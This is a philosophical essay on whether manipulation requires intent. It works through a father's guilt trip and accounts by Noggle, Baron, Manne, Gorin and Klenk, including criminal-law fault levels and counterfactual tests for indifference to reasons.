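# Manipulation without intent: carelessness and indifference to reasons, from people to language models

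## What makes an influence manipulative, and why do most accounts require intention?

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people think, feel or do. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers someone reasons and leaves her to weigh them, and from coercion, which uses force or threats to leave her little real choice. Familiar examples include flattery, nagging, peer pressure, guilt trips and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgement). The concept matters wherever consent is needed. Many medical ethicists hold, for instance, that a patient's consent to an operation is not valid if the surgeon manipulated her into giving it.

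Recent interest in the subject owes much to online platforms. A program may try many layouts and notifications and keep whichever holds users longest, although nobody chose the winning version in order to mislead anyone. The 2026 revision of *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) treats it as an open question whether such a program manipulates. The answer depends on what has to be true of a manipulator. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) observes that philosophers almost always portray manipulation as intentional. They agree much less about what the manipulator has to intend.

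### A guilt trip about New York

A case that the philosopher Anne Barnhill published in 2014, and that Michael Klenk quotes in full in *(Online) Manipulation*, shows the difficulty. Janice has booked a holiday in New York City. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and does not want her to go. Over a weekend together he tells her repeatedly that if she goes, he and her mother will be "sick with fear". He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she ought to feel that way for worrying her parents so much. Janice feels guilty and cancels the trip.

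Mike could have shown Janice the crime figures for the district where she meant to stay and left the decision to her, which would have been persuasion. He could have threatened to throw her out of the house, which would have been coercion. What he does instead seems to fall between the two, but defining manipulation as any influence between persuasion and coercion would include too much. A photograph of a diseased lung may put a smoker off cigarettes without telling him anything new, and a candidate who dresses up for an interview gives the panel little rational basis for judging how she looks on other days. Few people would call either manipulative. Jongepier and Klenk add that defining manipulation by elimination requires clear accounts of persuasion and coercion, which philosophers do not have.

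The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions about manipulation that are often confused. The identification question is which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong, and what makes it wrong when it is. One can hold that Mike manipulated Janice and still think he was right to do so, for instance if the danger was real and she would not listen to anything else. The philosopher Allen Wood argues for keeping the questions apart because, if "manipulative" simply meant "wrongful", calling an influence manipulative could not help explain what is wrong with it. The definitions below answer the identification question, although their proponents hope the answer will also make the moral objection easier to see.

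### Three things an influencer may intend

An influencer may intend only to change the target, as when Mike wants Janice to stay at home. He may also intend her to go wrong in some way, such as by forming a false belief or feeling more guilt than the situation warrants. And he may intend his influence to work in a particular way, such as through her guilt or without her noticing.

Jongepier and Klenk draw a related distinction between a general requirement, that manipulators be able to form intentions and act intentionally, and a specific requirement, which says what they must intend. Mike easily meets the general one because he acts with a clear aim and picks guilt knowing what it will do. Whether he intends Janice to go wrong is much less clear, because he thinks guilt is the correct thing for her to feel. This makes the case a useful test for the definitions that follow.

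### Leading someone astray

The most influential intention-based definition comes from Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*. His examples include a swindler posing as a policeman, Iago working on Othello's jealousy, Satan tempting Christ with bread, and a man who sulks until his friend gives in. Only some of these involve lies, so deception cannot be their common feature. Noggle proposes that in each case someone tries to lead another person astray.

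He then makes the metaphor precise. A manipulator can work on three "levers", namely belief, desire and emotion, and each has its own ideals:

- Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to all and only those that are true and relevant to the matter at hand.
- Desires should conform to the person's beliefs about what she has most reason to do.
- Emotions should be appropriate to the situation, and they should make its features stand out in proportion to their importance.

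On Noggle's definition, a person acts manipulatively when he tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or feelings "fall short of these ideals". Hardly anyone has ideal beliefs or feelings to begin with, so Noggle adds in a note that the manipulator tries to make them fall further short than they already do.

One of his examples shows how this works without deception. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and on Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks. He wants her sympathy to make her give his preference more weight than it deserves on an evening when hers should count for more, so he is trying to make an emotion fall short of its ideal. He is not trying to give her a new belief, since she already knows what he would like to eat.

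The definition needs someone to fix the ideals, because reasonable people disagree about how much anger or guilt a situation calls for. Noggle considers an objective standard and the target's own standard, and rejects both. What counts is what the influencer takes to be ideal for the target. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, turns this into an if-and-only-if definition. A manipulates R exactly when A intentionally influences R's attitudes so that they conform less closely than they otherwise would to what A, at that time, considers ideal for R. (Werner's wording covers influence that succeeds, whereas for Noggle the attempt is enough to make an action manipulative.)

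Noggle openly accepts that on this account, often called the trickery account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate anyone if he believes the fear is warranted. He can still be severely criticized, but for racism rather than manipulation. Werner finds this consequence unacceptable and imagines Egon, a man who sincerely believes that the ideal state for everyone else is whatever state serves him. Egon lies, flatters and plays on people's feelings all day, yet on this definition he never manipulates anyone.

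Mike is far milder than Egon, but he too does not count as a manipulator by Noggle's test, and for the same reason. He thinks Janice's guilt is appropriate, so in producing it he is not trying to move her away from what he regards as her ideal condition. In an earlier version of the case, from Barnhill's conference draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Janice is planning a trip to Brazil. Her father's real objection is the expense, and Barnhill supposes that he regards the guilt he causes as excessive. That father does manipulate by Noggle's test. The two fathers could say the same words with the same effect on their daughters, and the test would classify them differently only because of their private opinions about guilt.

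### Bad reasons and interference

In a 1995 passage about politics that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Claudia Mills says that a manipulator tries to change another person's beliefs and desires by offering "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", while knowing they are bad or faulty. Mills thus requires the manipulator to intend both to change the target and to do so through disguised bad reasons or arguments. She comes close to also requiring an intention that the target go wrong, since someone who knowingly passes off a bad reason as a good one is trying to get the target to accept it as good.

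Noggle thinks Mills's view parallels his own on beliefs, but he objects that it misses cases in which nobody offers any reasons, as when someone conditions another person's desires. Barnhill gives a more everyday counterexample, a seller who bakes cookies before a viewing so that the house will smell inviting. Mike presumably considers his wife's fear a good reason for Janice to stay at home. If so, he disguises nothing, and he isn't manipulative by Mills's definition either.

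Mills also writes that, for the manipulator, reasons are tools, and a bad one can work as well as a good one or better. This suggests something different from her definition, because a person who sees reasons this way would use a good one just as readily if it worked, and need not want anybody to reason badly.

Massimo Renzo's 2025 account defines manipulation by its effect on the target's own efforts to act well, rather than by disguise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's wording, to manipulate people is to interfere intentionally with their "efforts to adequately respond to their reasons for action", in order to make them fall short. They can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo stresses that the manipulator exploits the target's capacity to reason rather than switching it off, because the plan works only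 if the target deliberates and then acts on the result. The manipulator's intention therefore has all three contents: to change what the target does, to do it through the target's own practical reasoning, and to have that reasoning fall short.

Mike's case is harder to settle here. If he believes that Janice is overlooking a real reason, her parents' distress, then he is trying to help her respond to it, however clumsily. But he objects to the trip because it is dangerous, and he may be content for her to stay home out of guilt without ever thinking about the danger. Renzo's clause about wrong reasons might then apply, provided that Mike intends her to act on guilt instead of the danger and does not merely accept that she will. The account would also have to say which reasons count, since the reasons Janice has may differ from the ones she or her father believes she has. According to the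 encyclopedia, accounts of this kind are hard to assess until they settle that point.

### Hidden influence

A rival definition, prominent in writing on digital technology, focuses on how the influence works rather than on the target's errors. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) hold that manipulation is hidden influence. In a passage Klenk quotes, they say that influencing people covertly means influencing them "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and could not easily become aware of if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. They add that, strictly speaking, the manipulator succeeds only if the target remains unaware.

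The proposal clearly distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A persuader needs the other person to see the reasons and a coercer needs her to see the threat, so both have to work in the open. The proposal also fits subliminal messages, framing effects and much of what worries people about targeted advertising. The role of intention is less clear. The definition concerns the target's awareness, and Klenk notes that it allows someone to manipulate by covertly influencing another person without meaning to. He thinks the more plausible reading is that the manipulator hides the influence on purpose and succeeds. On that reading, the manipulator must intend to change the target and to keep the influence hidden, but need not intend her to go wrong.

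Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because they are often obvious. Janice may know what her father is doing, and feel guilty and cancel all the same. Mike's purpose isn't hidden either. He has made no secret of wanting her at home, and Klenk points out that he might even admit any further motive and still influence her. Defenders of the view can reply that the case isn't manipulation. Susser and his colleagues, as Werner reports, treat open influence of this sort as persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or as coercion. Neither label fits Mike very well, because he doesn't threaten Janice and leaves her free to go, but relies on the pressure of repeated guilt far more than on anything he asks her to consider.

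Klenk also objects that if manipulation must stay hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target sees through it. This objection does not depend on intuitions about guilt trips. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer happens to notice. The salesman has acted no differently, and it seems odd that whether he manipulated the buyer should depend on the buyer's luck in noticing. The view could instead require only *attempted* hiding, which would answer the objection about luck. But it would still not count the open guilt trip as manipulation, because Mike does not try to hide anything.

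### What the intention requirement achieves

None of these definitions fits Mike's case cleanly, so why have philosophers been so attached to requiring intention? One reason is that the requirement distinguishes manipulation from accident. If Janice had overheard her father confessing his fears to her mother, she might have felt just as guilty and still cancelled, but he would not have manipulated her. The requirement also excludes honest mistakes. If Mike had given her crime figures that he wrongly believed were current, he would have given her a false belief without manipulating her.

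Noggle relies especially on a comparison with lying. A person lies when he asserts what he does not believe in order to get someone else to believe it, even if it turns out to be true. Noggle argues that a person likewise acts manipulatively when he tries to lead someone away from what he himself considers ideal, even if he is mistaken about the ideal. This explains why the same method, such as describing starving children in vivid detail, can be either moral persuasion or playing on the emotions, depending on whether the speaker thinks the resulting sadness is proportionate.

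Intention also seems to connect manipulation with blame. Jongepier and Klenk borrow an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron in which someone apologises for manipulating a friend, adding that she did not mean to and had no idea she was doing it. The apology sounds strange, perhaps because people do not manipulate by mistake. Noggle also defends the intention requirement on practical grounds, since it makes little sense to forbid an action if people cannot tell when they are doing it. His account of why manipulation is wrong follows from his definition, because someone who tries to lead another person astray tries to thwart her as a rational and moral agent. He concedes that outsiders often cannot tell whether this has happened, as they would have to know what the influencer thought appropriate and what effect he expected to have.

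However, these arguments do not all support the same requirement. To exclude accidents, it is enough to require that the influencer intends to change the target. Baron's apology shows at most that manipulators act on purpose, and leaves open what their purpose must be. Excluding honest error requires more, because a sincere adviser also intends to change someone's mind, but he differs from a manipulator both in taking care to get the facts right and in having no wish to mislead. Blame does not settle the matter either, since people readily blame a driver who meant no harm but did not look. Only the parallel with lying clearly supports requiring an intention to lead the target into error, and it is disputed whether manipulation resembles lying in this respect.

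In 2025, Noggle reformulated his view to say that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Klenk instead locates the fault in a lack of care about whether the means of influence reveal reasons to the target. Mike wanted Janice to stay home and used her guilt because it was likely to keep her there. Perhaps he never considered whether it would help her see a good reason to stay. Does he manipulate her only if he intends her to make a mistake, or is it enough that he does not care whether she sees a good reason?

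## Can people manipulate without intending to mislead?

Two chapters in the 2014 collection *Manipulation: Theory and Practice* argue that definitions of manipulation often require too much of the manipulator's intentions. They are Marcia Baron's *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (mens rea is the criminal law term for a guilty state of mind) and Kate Manne's *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive*. Baron and Manne both accept that the manipulator's state of mind matters, but they doubt that she must intend to mislead anyone or be aware of everything she is trying to do.

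### Getting one's way recklessly

In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron says that a manipulator may have only "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator intends to get the other person to do what they want, and is reckless about how they do it. Someone can have both the intent and the recklessness without any view about whether the target will end up with false beliefs or excessive feelings.

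Mike, the father who used guilt to keep Janice away from New York, did not count as manipulative under Noggle's test because he thought her guilt was appropriate. But he wanted her to stay at home, and if he kept telling her about her parents' fear without caring how it affected her judgement, he meets Baron's description regardless of what he thought about guilt.

The conference draft *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* describes a gentler case. A single woman would like to meet someone, but in her own way. Her friends carefully time a dinner party and seat her next to a man they have picked out. They want her to be happy and need not want her to believe anything false. If they manipulate her, the fault must lie in how they pursue their aim, since the aim itself is kind.

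An earlier paper by Baron, *Manipulativeness* (2003), helps explain why she looks for the fault there. She treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, an excess in how, when and for what ends a person tries to influence others. Someone at the opposite extreme lets a drunken guest drive home, or never offers useful advice. People can have such a vice without planning to act badly, much as a stingy host may think he is just being sensible with money.

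However, the encyclopedia objects that this description does not separate manipulation from other excesses. A person who keeps offering sound arguments to someone who has asked to be left alone also tries too hard to influence her, but he doesn't seem to be manipulating her. Baron's combination of intent and recklessness has a similar problem, because a man who threatens his daughter may also be set on getting his way and reckless about how he does it. The combination is more convincing as a minimum requirement for a manipulator's state of mind than as a full definition.

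Baron adds that manipulators need not be aware of their own aim. This can be reconciled with her example of the strange apology for unwitting manipulation if the apology is strange because the speaker claims to have had no such aim at all. It would not be strange to say, "I see now that I was trying to make you stay."

### Joan's presents

Manne's main example involves this kind of ignorance. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the case, it seems plausible both that the presents are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty and that Joan does not consciously intend this.

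Manne later goes further and suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. One can imagine a widow who promises herself not to make her son feel guilty about moving abroad, then tells him brightly that he mustn't worry and that she will probably manage the stairs. She may sincerely believe she has kept her promise, even though everyone else in the room can tell she has broken it.

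One reply is that Joan has the intention but does not know it. If her presents became more lavish whenever her relatives missed a visit, and if cheerful thanks disappointed her, that would be evidence that she wanted them to feel guilty. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* leaves room for this reply. According to a note in the draft, manipulative behaviour has to be intentional but need not be "entirely deliberate or self-transparent". On this reading, Joan is a counterexample only to accounts that require a conscious intention.

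The reply is plausible, but it weakens Noggle's practical case for requiring intention. That case assumes that people can tell when they are manipulating others. If Joan can hide her intention from herself, her relatives may be better able than she is to tell whether she is being manipulative.

The other reply is that Joan does not manipulate anyone. Some definitions imply this. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver wrote in 1992 that a manipulator brings pressure to bear "in a deliberate and calculated way", which Joan does not. Noggle similarly holds that people who sulk because they sincerely believe they deserve more attention do not act manipulatively, although he acknowledges in a note that some people find this counterintuitive. The philosopher Gillian Brock asked him about an advertiser who sincerely believes in his product and promotes it by non-rational means. Noggle answers that the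 advertiser is not a manipulator because he is sincere, just as an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying.

Noggle thinks sincere sulkers are at fault for selfishness, which calls for attempts to awaken their altruism and sympathy. This is a reasonable argument for distinguishing selfishness from manipulativeness, since telling a child to stop scheming is useless if the child isn't scheming.

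Noggle's reasoning would excuse too much in Joan's case, though. She thinks her relatives owe her attention, so she may also think they ought to feel guilty. If so, she would not be acting manipulatively by his test even if she had consciously planned her whole campaign. The comparison with lying is also imperfect. The flat-earth preacher states his belief openly, so his listeners can dispute it. A sincere sulker could also say "I think you owe me more of your time", and his friend could question that. His sincerity about what he deserves does not make up for sulking instead.

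### Children and people with the habit

Small children are a problem for any account of manipulation that requires elaborate intentions. A three-year-old who wails until his grandmother gives him a biscuit may be too young to know how much sympathy he deserves, let alone to want her to feel more than that. Noggle accepts that much of children's sulking is not manipulative, because he thinks they sincerely overrate their importance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as counterintuitive to say that children cannot act manipulatively, even if their age makes them less blameworthy.

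The same difficulty arises with adults for whom manipulation has become a habit. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, writes that for some patients with personality disorders it is "an integral part of their interpersonal style". Werner reports a reviewer's similar point about Egon, the man who thinks that other people are in their ideal state when they serve him. Egon seems to have the traits that psychologists call the dark triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), and people with these traits are "routinely described as manipulative". Denying that such people manipulate, on the grounds that they are not responsible for what they do, builds blame into the concept of manipulation. Clinicians' usage is fairly weak evidence, however, since they may use the word for behaviour that is hard to deal with, without a definition in mind.

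Habit makes an aim less conscious without removing it. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking, but still does it in order to drive. A habitual flatterer may likewise flatter without a plan, but if he mostly flatters people who can do something for him, his habit serves an aim. The three-year-old who wants the biscuit also has an aim. Bowers suggests that manipulation can also be a normal response to imprisonment, a quiet way of fighting back, and the encyclopedia adds that children often have no other effective way to get what they want. In all these cases the person wants something from others, which is the half of Baron's combination that she calls intent.

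### Four levels of fault in one guilt trip

The other half, recklessness, is a technical term in criminal law. Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for US state legislatures, distinguishes four levels of fault, including recklessness. Courts apply these levels separately to each element of an offence, so a person can act on purpose in one respect and recklessly in another, as in Baron's combination. For example, a man who leaves a restaurant in somebody else's coat takes that coat on purpose, but he may be only reckless about whether it is his.

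Suppose Mike's guilt trip is worrying because Janice may feel guiltier than the situation warrants and cancel as a result. In each of the following versions, Mike wants her to stay home and tells her that her parents will be sick with fear.

- Mike acts purposely if it is his conscious object to make her feel excessive guilt.
- He acts knowingly if he is practically certain that she will feel excessive guilt but does not aim at it. He would be just as pleased if the crime figures kept her at home.
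- He acts recklessly if he is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that she will feel excessive guilt, and consciously disregards it. Under the Code, this must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation.
- He acts negligently if the risk never occurs to him but should have, perhaps because she has twice given up plans after conversations like this one. His failure to notice must be a gross departure from the care that a reasonable person would take. (Outside the criminal law, people also call someone negligent who noticed a risk and took too little care.)

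Mike clearly tries to lead Janice astray only in the first version. If manipulation requires such an attempt, he does not manipulate her even in the second version, where he is practically certain that she will cancel for a bad reason and goes ahead anyway. It is hard to believe that he manipulates her if he aims at her excessive guilt but not if he merely accepts it. This is probably the best case for Baron's view that the only intention manipulation requires is the intention to get one's way.

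The legal term does not fit Baron's view exactly, however, because the Code counts people as reckless only if the risk they take is unjustifiable. If New York really were very dangerous and nothing else would have stopped Janice, Mike might have been justified in taking the risk. He would then not be reckless, and on a strict reading of Baron's combination, he would not be a manipulator either. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Baron thinks the presumption against manipulation sometimes fails and is sometimes outweighed, so she allows for justified manipulation. To include cases of this reckless kind, she needs a looser sense of recklessness, in which people can be cavalier about their methods even when the result excuses them.

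The Code's definitions also assume more self-knowledge than Baron does. The Code defines purpose as a *conscious* object, so Joan does not act purposely in its sense if she is unaware of what she wants from her relatives. She could still be reckless if she has noticed that her presents embarrass them and carries on. If she has noticed neither her aim nor its effect, she is at most negligent. As an exception, the Code still counts a person as reckless if he misses a risk only because he chose to get drunk. A similar exception might apply to Joan if she misses the risk only because she avoids thinking about why she gives the presents.

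### Hart on people who did not think

In *Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people can be to blame for something that never crossed their minds. He was replying to some lawyers who thought of negligence as merely a blank mind and could not see how that could be a fault. Hart answered that calling someone negligent means that he failed to take precautions a reasonable person would have taken. If a workman on a roof throws rubble into a busy street without looking, "I didn't think" does not excuse him, because he could have thought and looked.

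Hart's argument also limits who can be blamed for negligence. He asks whether the person fell below the standard of care that a reasonable person would have met and, separately, whether that person, with his own physical and mental capacities, could have met it. A court that asks only the first question may punish people for failing to do what they could not do. People are therefore to blame for negligence only if they were able to take care and had a fair opportunity to do so.

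Mike and Joan are presumably ordinary adults who could have asked themselves what they were doing. The three-year-old could not have, so he is not to blame on this ground, whether or not his wailing is manipulative. Whether habitual manipulators are to blame will vary from person to person, because a disorder may weaken someone's capacity to notice what she does to others without destroying it. Hart was writing about individuals, and for negligence by companies we would also have to decide whose capacities count.

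All this shows that people can be to blame for what they failed to notice, but not that negligence can turn an influence into manipulation. There is reason to doubt that it can. If Mike had shown Janice outdated crime figures by honest mistake, he would not have manipulated her, and that seems true even if any reasonable person would have checked the date. He would be negligent, but he would still be trying to show her why she should stay at home.

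### Careful planning without concern

When Mike uses the outdated figures, he is careless but not indifferent, because he wants Janice to understand the danger. Indifference is the lack of such a concern. It differs from the Code's four levels, which depend on what a person aims at, is aware of, and ought to notice.

A person can be indifferent and still plan carefully. Suppose a fundraiser tests twelve versions of a letter on small groups of donors and checks the results twice. The version that makes readers ashamed of their comfortable lives raises the most money, so he sends it to everyone. He doesn't want anyone to feel excessive shame, and he would have sent the charity's audited results instead if they had raised more. His choice didn't depend on whether the shame gives donors a good reason to contribute. He is equally indifferent whether the shame is excessive or proportionate, but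 his fault under the Code may differ. If he realises that it will often be excessive, he may be acting knowingly or recklessly. If it happens to be proportionate, he may not be at fault at any of the Code's four levels.

Werner cites a purer example from Barnhill, an "extreme narcissist" called Maria who has no opinion about what is rationally or morally ideal for other people, so she cannot be trying to move them away from what she considers ideal for them. She can still plan her influence in detail, but an account that requires an intention to lead people astray has no obvious way to count her as a manipulator.

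Negligence can also occur without indifference. Patients may be more willing to have an operation if told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if told that 10 per cent die. A tired surgeon who wants her patient to understand the choice might give only the survival figure and not notice how it sways him. She is careless in the everyday sense but not indifferent to his reasons. Klenk used to call the manipulator's fault negligence, which is misleading if it suggests that manipulators are like this surgeon.

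Mike, Joan, the three-year-old, the fundraiser and Maria all want something from somebody. Baron's argument depends on this, because it relaxes the requirements on how people pursue their aims and whether they are aware of them, but still requires an intention to influence. It therefore cannot show that an agent with no intentions could manipulate anyone. If a program that keeps whichever notification holds users longest has no intentions, it has no aim of getting its way to pursue recklessly, unless something other than an intention can supply that aim.

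## What is it to influence someone while indifferent to their reasons?

An indifferent influencer can still use good reasons. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, retells a case that the philosopher Moti Gorin published in 2014. A politician gives voters rational arguments without caring whether the arguments are true. She uses them because she thinks they are the most effective way to win the election. Voters who follow her arguments may end up with true beliefs and good reasons to vote for her, so it is hard to say that she has misled them. Klenk suggests that she still manipulates them, because she cares only about whether her tactics work.

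### Influence that fails to track reasons

Gorin argues in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* that manipulation is a process of influence between people that fails to track reasons. An influence tracks reasons if it would have been different had the reasons been different. In one of Gorin's examples, Carlos tells his boss Lucinda that her overhaul of the distribution system was brilliant. He believes it was, but he has just had a worrying performance review and would have said the same if he had thought she was incompetent. It is a matter of luck that the praise he gives her is deserved.

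Gorin points out that someone trying to persuade a friend rationally will typically stop if he realises halfway through that his argument is unsound, even if she hasn't noticed the mistake and is going along with him. He wants her to be convinced for the right reasons, whereas Carlos would carry on despite the mistake.

Influence can fail to track reasons in its aim as well as in its means. A swindler knows that his victim has no good reason to hand over her savings. The politician may be asking voters to do what they have good reason to do, but that isn't why she asks them. Suppose a doctor frames the survival figures so that her patient will choose the operation that is best for him. Her aim tracks his reasons, because she would stop if she learned that the operation would harm him. Gorin still counts her as a manipulator, because she chose the framing only for its effect and it has no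 connection with the reasons for having the operation.

Gorin also describes a man who plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. So she will believe it, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and facts she can easily check. If she later finds his diary, Gorin says, she can reasonably conclude that he was manipulating her the whole time, including when he gave her the good advice.

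Gorin keeps a role for intention. In his draft, manipulators deliberately influence others through processes that fail to track reasons. His 2018 wording still requires the failure to track reasons to be deliberate. This is a demanding requirement, because Carlos flatters Lucinda deliberately but may never have thought about whether his flattery tracks reasons.

Klenk's account drops this requirement and looks only at the means of influence. In his 2021 draft *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk rejects the idea that manipulators are people who don't care whether the change they want is reasonable for the target. His counterexample is a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine. The marketer need not care about the goals of everyone who walks past, and Klenk thinks he manipulates nobody. This seems right, but only if the marketer listed the benefits to show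 people why they might want the medicine. If he chose the list because it sold more than a picture of a sunset, he is in the same position as Gorin's politician, even though the poster would look the same.

### From carelessness to indifference

Klenk's 2020 chapter *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* gives the earliest version of the account. It holds that M aims to manipulate S only if M aims to have S behave in a certain way, b, by some method, m, and "M disregards whether m reveals eventually existing reasons for b to S". By "eventually existing" reasons Klenk means reasons that may or may not exist. M can therefore be at fault even if S has excellent reasons to do what M wants. Klenk imagines a typical manipulator thinking, "I would have chosen m even if it did not reveal your reasons".

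"Only if" makes these conditions necessary for manipulation but doesn't make them sufficient. Yet the chapter then argues that some newsfeed algorithms manipulate people because they meet the conditions, which requires the conditions to be sufficient. *(Online) Manipulation* (published online in 2021 and in print in 2022) fixes this by replacing "only if" with "if and only if". Klenk also extends the definition there from behaviour to anything that M wants S to "do, think, or feel", and adds that the manipulator need not be conscious of being willing to use the method regardless.

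In the 2021 draft, Klenk keeps the idea but calls manipulation "negligent influence". By 2024 he calls his account the indifference view, and defines manipulation as influence aimed at a goal, where the chosen means "are not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the target".

Klenk gave up "carelessness" because it made people think of lazy or sloppy manipulators, when many manipulators plan with great care. He had tried to prevent this misunderstanding in the 2020 chapter by explaining that he meant "careless" in the sense in which a person might be carefree about what others think of him, though such a person may well have a good reputation. "Negligence" has the further disadvantage of implying fault, whereas Klenk thinks that manipulation is often permissible. He had already said in the 2020 chapter that carelessness was not negligence.

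"Indifference" also suits a comparison that Klenk draws from the start. Noggle modelled manipulation on lying, while Klenk models it on what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech by someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, but a bullshitter can ignore it. Klenk's 2024 example is someone who shares a fake news story to show which group he belongs to. He may not want anyone to believe the story, and he doesn't care whether it is true.

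The change of definition matters more than the change of name. Iago needs to stop Othello from seeing that he has every reason to trust his wife, so he cares whether his methods reveal reasons and picks them partly to make sure they don't. Taken literally, the 2020 and 2022 wording excludes him, as does the everyday meaning of "indifferent". The 2024 wording includes him because the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain his methods. It covers people who want to hide reasons as well as people who don't care whether they reveal them.

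All the versions also include a purpose condition to exclude accidents. In the 2020 and 2022 versions, the manipulator must aim at some effect on the target. In the 2024 version, a function can replace the aim. Klenk's example is a website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel. This is no accident, because the design has the function of locking customers in, whether or not any particular person intended that.

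### Two conditionals

The 2021 draft contains the most precise statement of the carelessness condition. In it Klenk puts forward two conditionals, and someone who influences a person without manipulating her satisfies both:

- (I) Had the method not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
- (II) Had the influencer chosen method M, M would have revealed reasons to the target.

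Klenk's formal definition counts violating either of them as manipulation, although the sentence leading up to it refers to violating both. Carlos, for example, would have praised Lucinda's overhaul even if it had been a failure, and his praise would then not have shown her any reason to be proud of it. He therefore violates (I) and is a manipulator.

The conditionals resemble those Robert Nozick used to define knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Nozick held that a person knows something only if her belief tracks the truth, meaning that she would not believe it if it were false and would believe it if it were true. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the one moment when it is right doesn't know the time, because she would have believed it was the same time if she had looked an hour later.

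Conditional (I) has the same form as Nozick's requirement that a person would not believe something if it were false, with choosing a method in place of believing and revealing reasons in place of truth. Conditional (II) is closer to what later philosophers called safety than to Nozick's other requirement. Safety is the condition that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not easily have held it falsely. To match Nozick's other requirement, (II) would have to be that the influencer would have chosen the method if it had revealed reasons, but (II) goes from the choice to the reasons.

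To test the conditionals, we need to know when a counterfactual is true. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard semantics. We consider the possible situations where the "had" clause is true, and pick out those most like the actual situation. The counterfactual is true if the "would" clause is true in them. If the "had" clause is actually true, the most similar situation is the actual one, so the counterfactual is true if the "would" clause is actually true, and false if it isn't.

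On this reading, an honest mistake can count as manipulation. Suppose again that Mike shows Janice old crime figures that he believes are current, so that she will understand the danger, but the district has since become perfectly safe. The figures reveal no reason to stay at home, because crime no longer gives her one. Mike chose a method that did not reveal reasons, so (II) is false of him and he counts as a manipulator. Requiring both conditionals to be violated would not help. (I) is also false of him, because his method did not reveal reasons and he did not choose a different one.

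Nozick did not accept the standard treatment of counterfactuals whose "had" clause is true. He wanted them to hold in nearby situations as well as in the actual one. His reading makes (II) harder to satisfy. Mike still violates it in the actual situation, and he could now violate it even with correct figures if the website he took them from is often wrong.

The conditionals also miss some people who should count as manipulators. Klenk thinks it must be possible to manipulate Mr Spock, the supremely logical officer in *Star Trek*, and he added (II) to allow for this. Suppose that the only way to influence Spock is to send him written proofs, which always reveal reasons to him. There is then no possible situation in which the method fails to reveal reasons, and the standard semantics treats a counterfactual with an impossible "had" clause as true. So (I) is true of anyone who writes to Spock,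 however cynical. But (II) is also true of the cynic, because whatever proof he chooses will reveal reasons. The two conditionals together therefore still do not count him as a manipulator.

Nobody is quite like Spock, but the politician can escape in the same way if her voters are good at spotting bad arguments. If her arguments had not revealed reasons, they would not have won votes and she would have tried something else, so (I) is true of her. Her arguments are sound, so (II) is true too. The man who spends two months preparing a lie may also satisfy both. Gorin imagines that the man might want his friend to trust him for good reasons only because other people could talk her out of trusting him for bad ones. On an audience like this, a cynic's method works exactly as it would if an honest person used it. The cynic differs in why he uses it, which neither conditional covers.

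### Why the influencer chose these means

Under the 2024 definition, whether someone manipulates depends on why they chose their means of influence, so an honest error is not manipulation. Mike did not manipulate Janice, because he chose the crime figures to show her a reason, even though they didn't show her one.

The cynic who writes to Spock is a harder case. He could argue that he did aim to reveal reasons. He knew that nothing else would move Spock, so he looked for the clearest proof and threw out several drafts because Spock would not have seen the point of them. The aim of revealing reasons explains why he sent this proof, though he had that aim only because he wanted to get his way. If it is enough to aim at revealing reasons as a means to something else, he does not count as indifferent to reasons, and the politician may not either.

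Klenk evidently thinks that revealing reasons to someone isn't enough to avoid manipulating them if it is only a means to something else. In the draft he writes that the manipulator "does not pursue the revealing of reasons as a final end", and a note in the 2020 chapter applies the same standard to software that reveals reasons only to gain its users' trust. However, this standard would count many conscientious people as manipulators. Suppose a surgeon explains the risks of an operation fully and checks that her patient has understood them, but only because she would otherwise lose her licence. She doesn't value his understanding for its own sake, yet it would be odd to say that she manipulates him.

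Gorin's example of the man who notices a flaw in his own argument suggests that we can better distinguish the surgeon from the politician by what each does when revealing reasons conflicts with getting results. The surgeon will correct a patient who misreads a figure in a way that makes him keener to have the operation, because her licence depends on his understanding. The politician won't correct a voter who misunderstands her in a way that makes him keener to vote for her.

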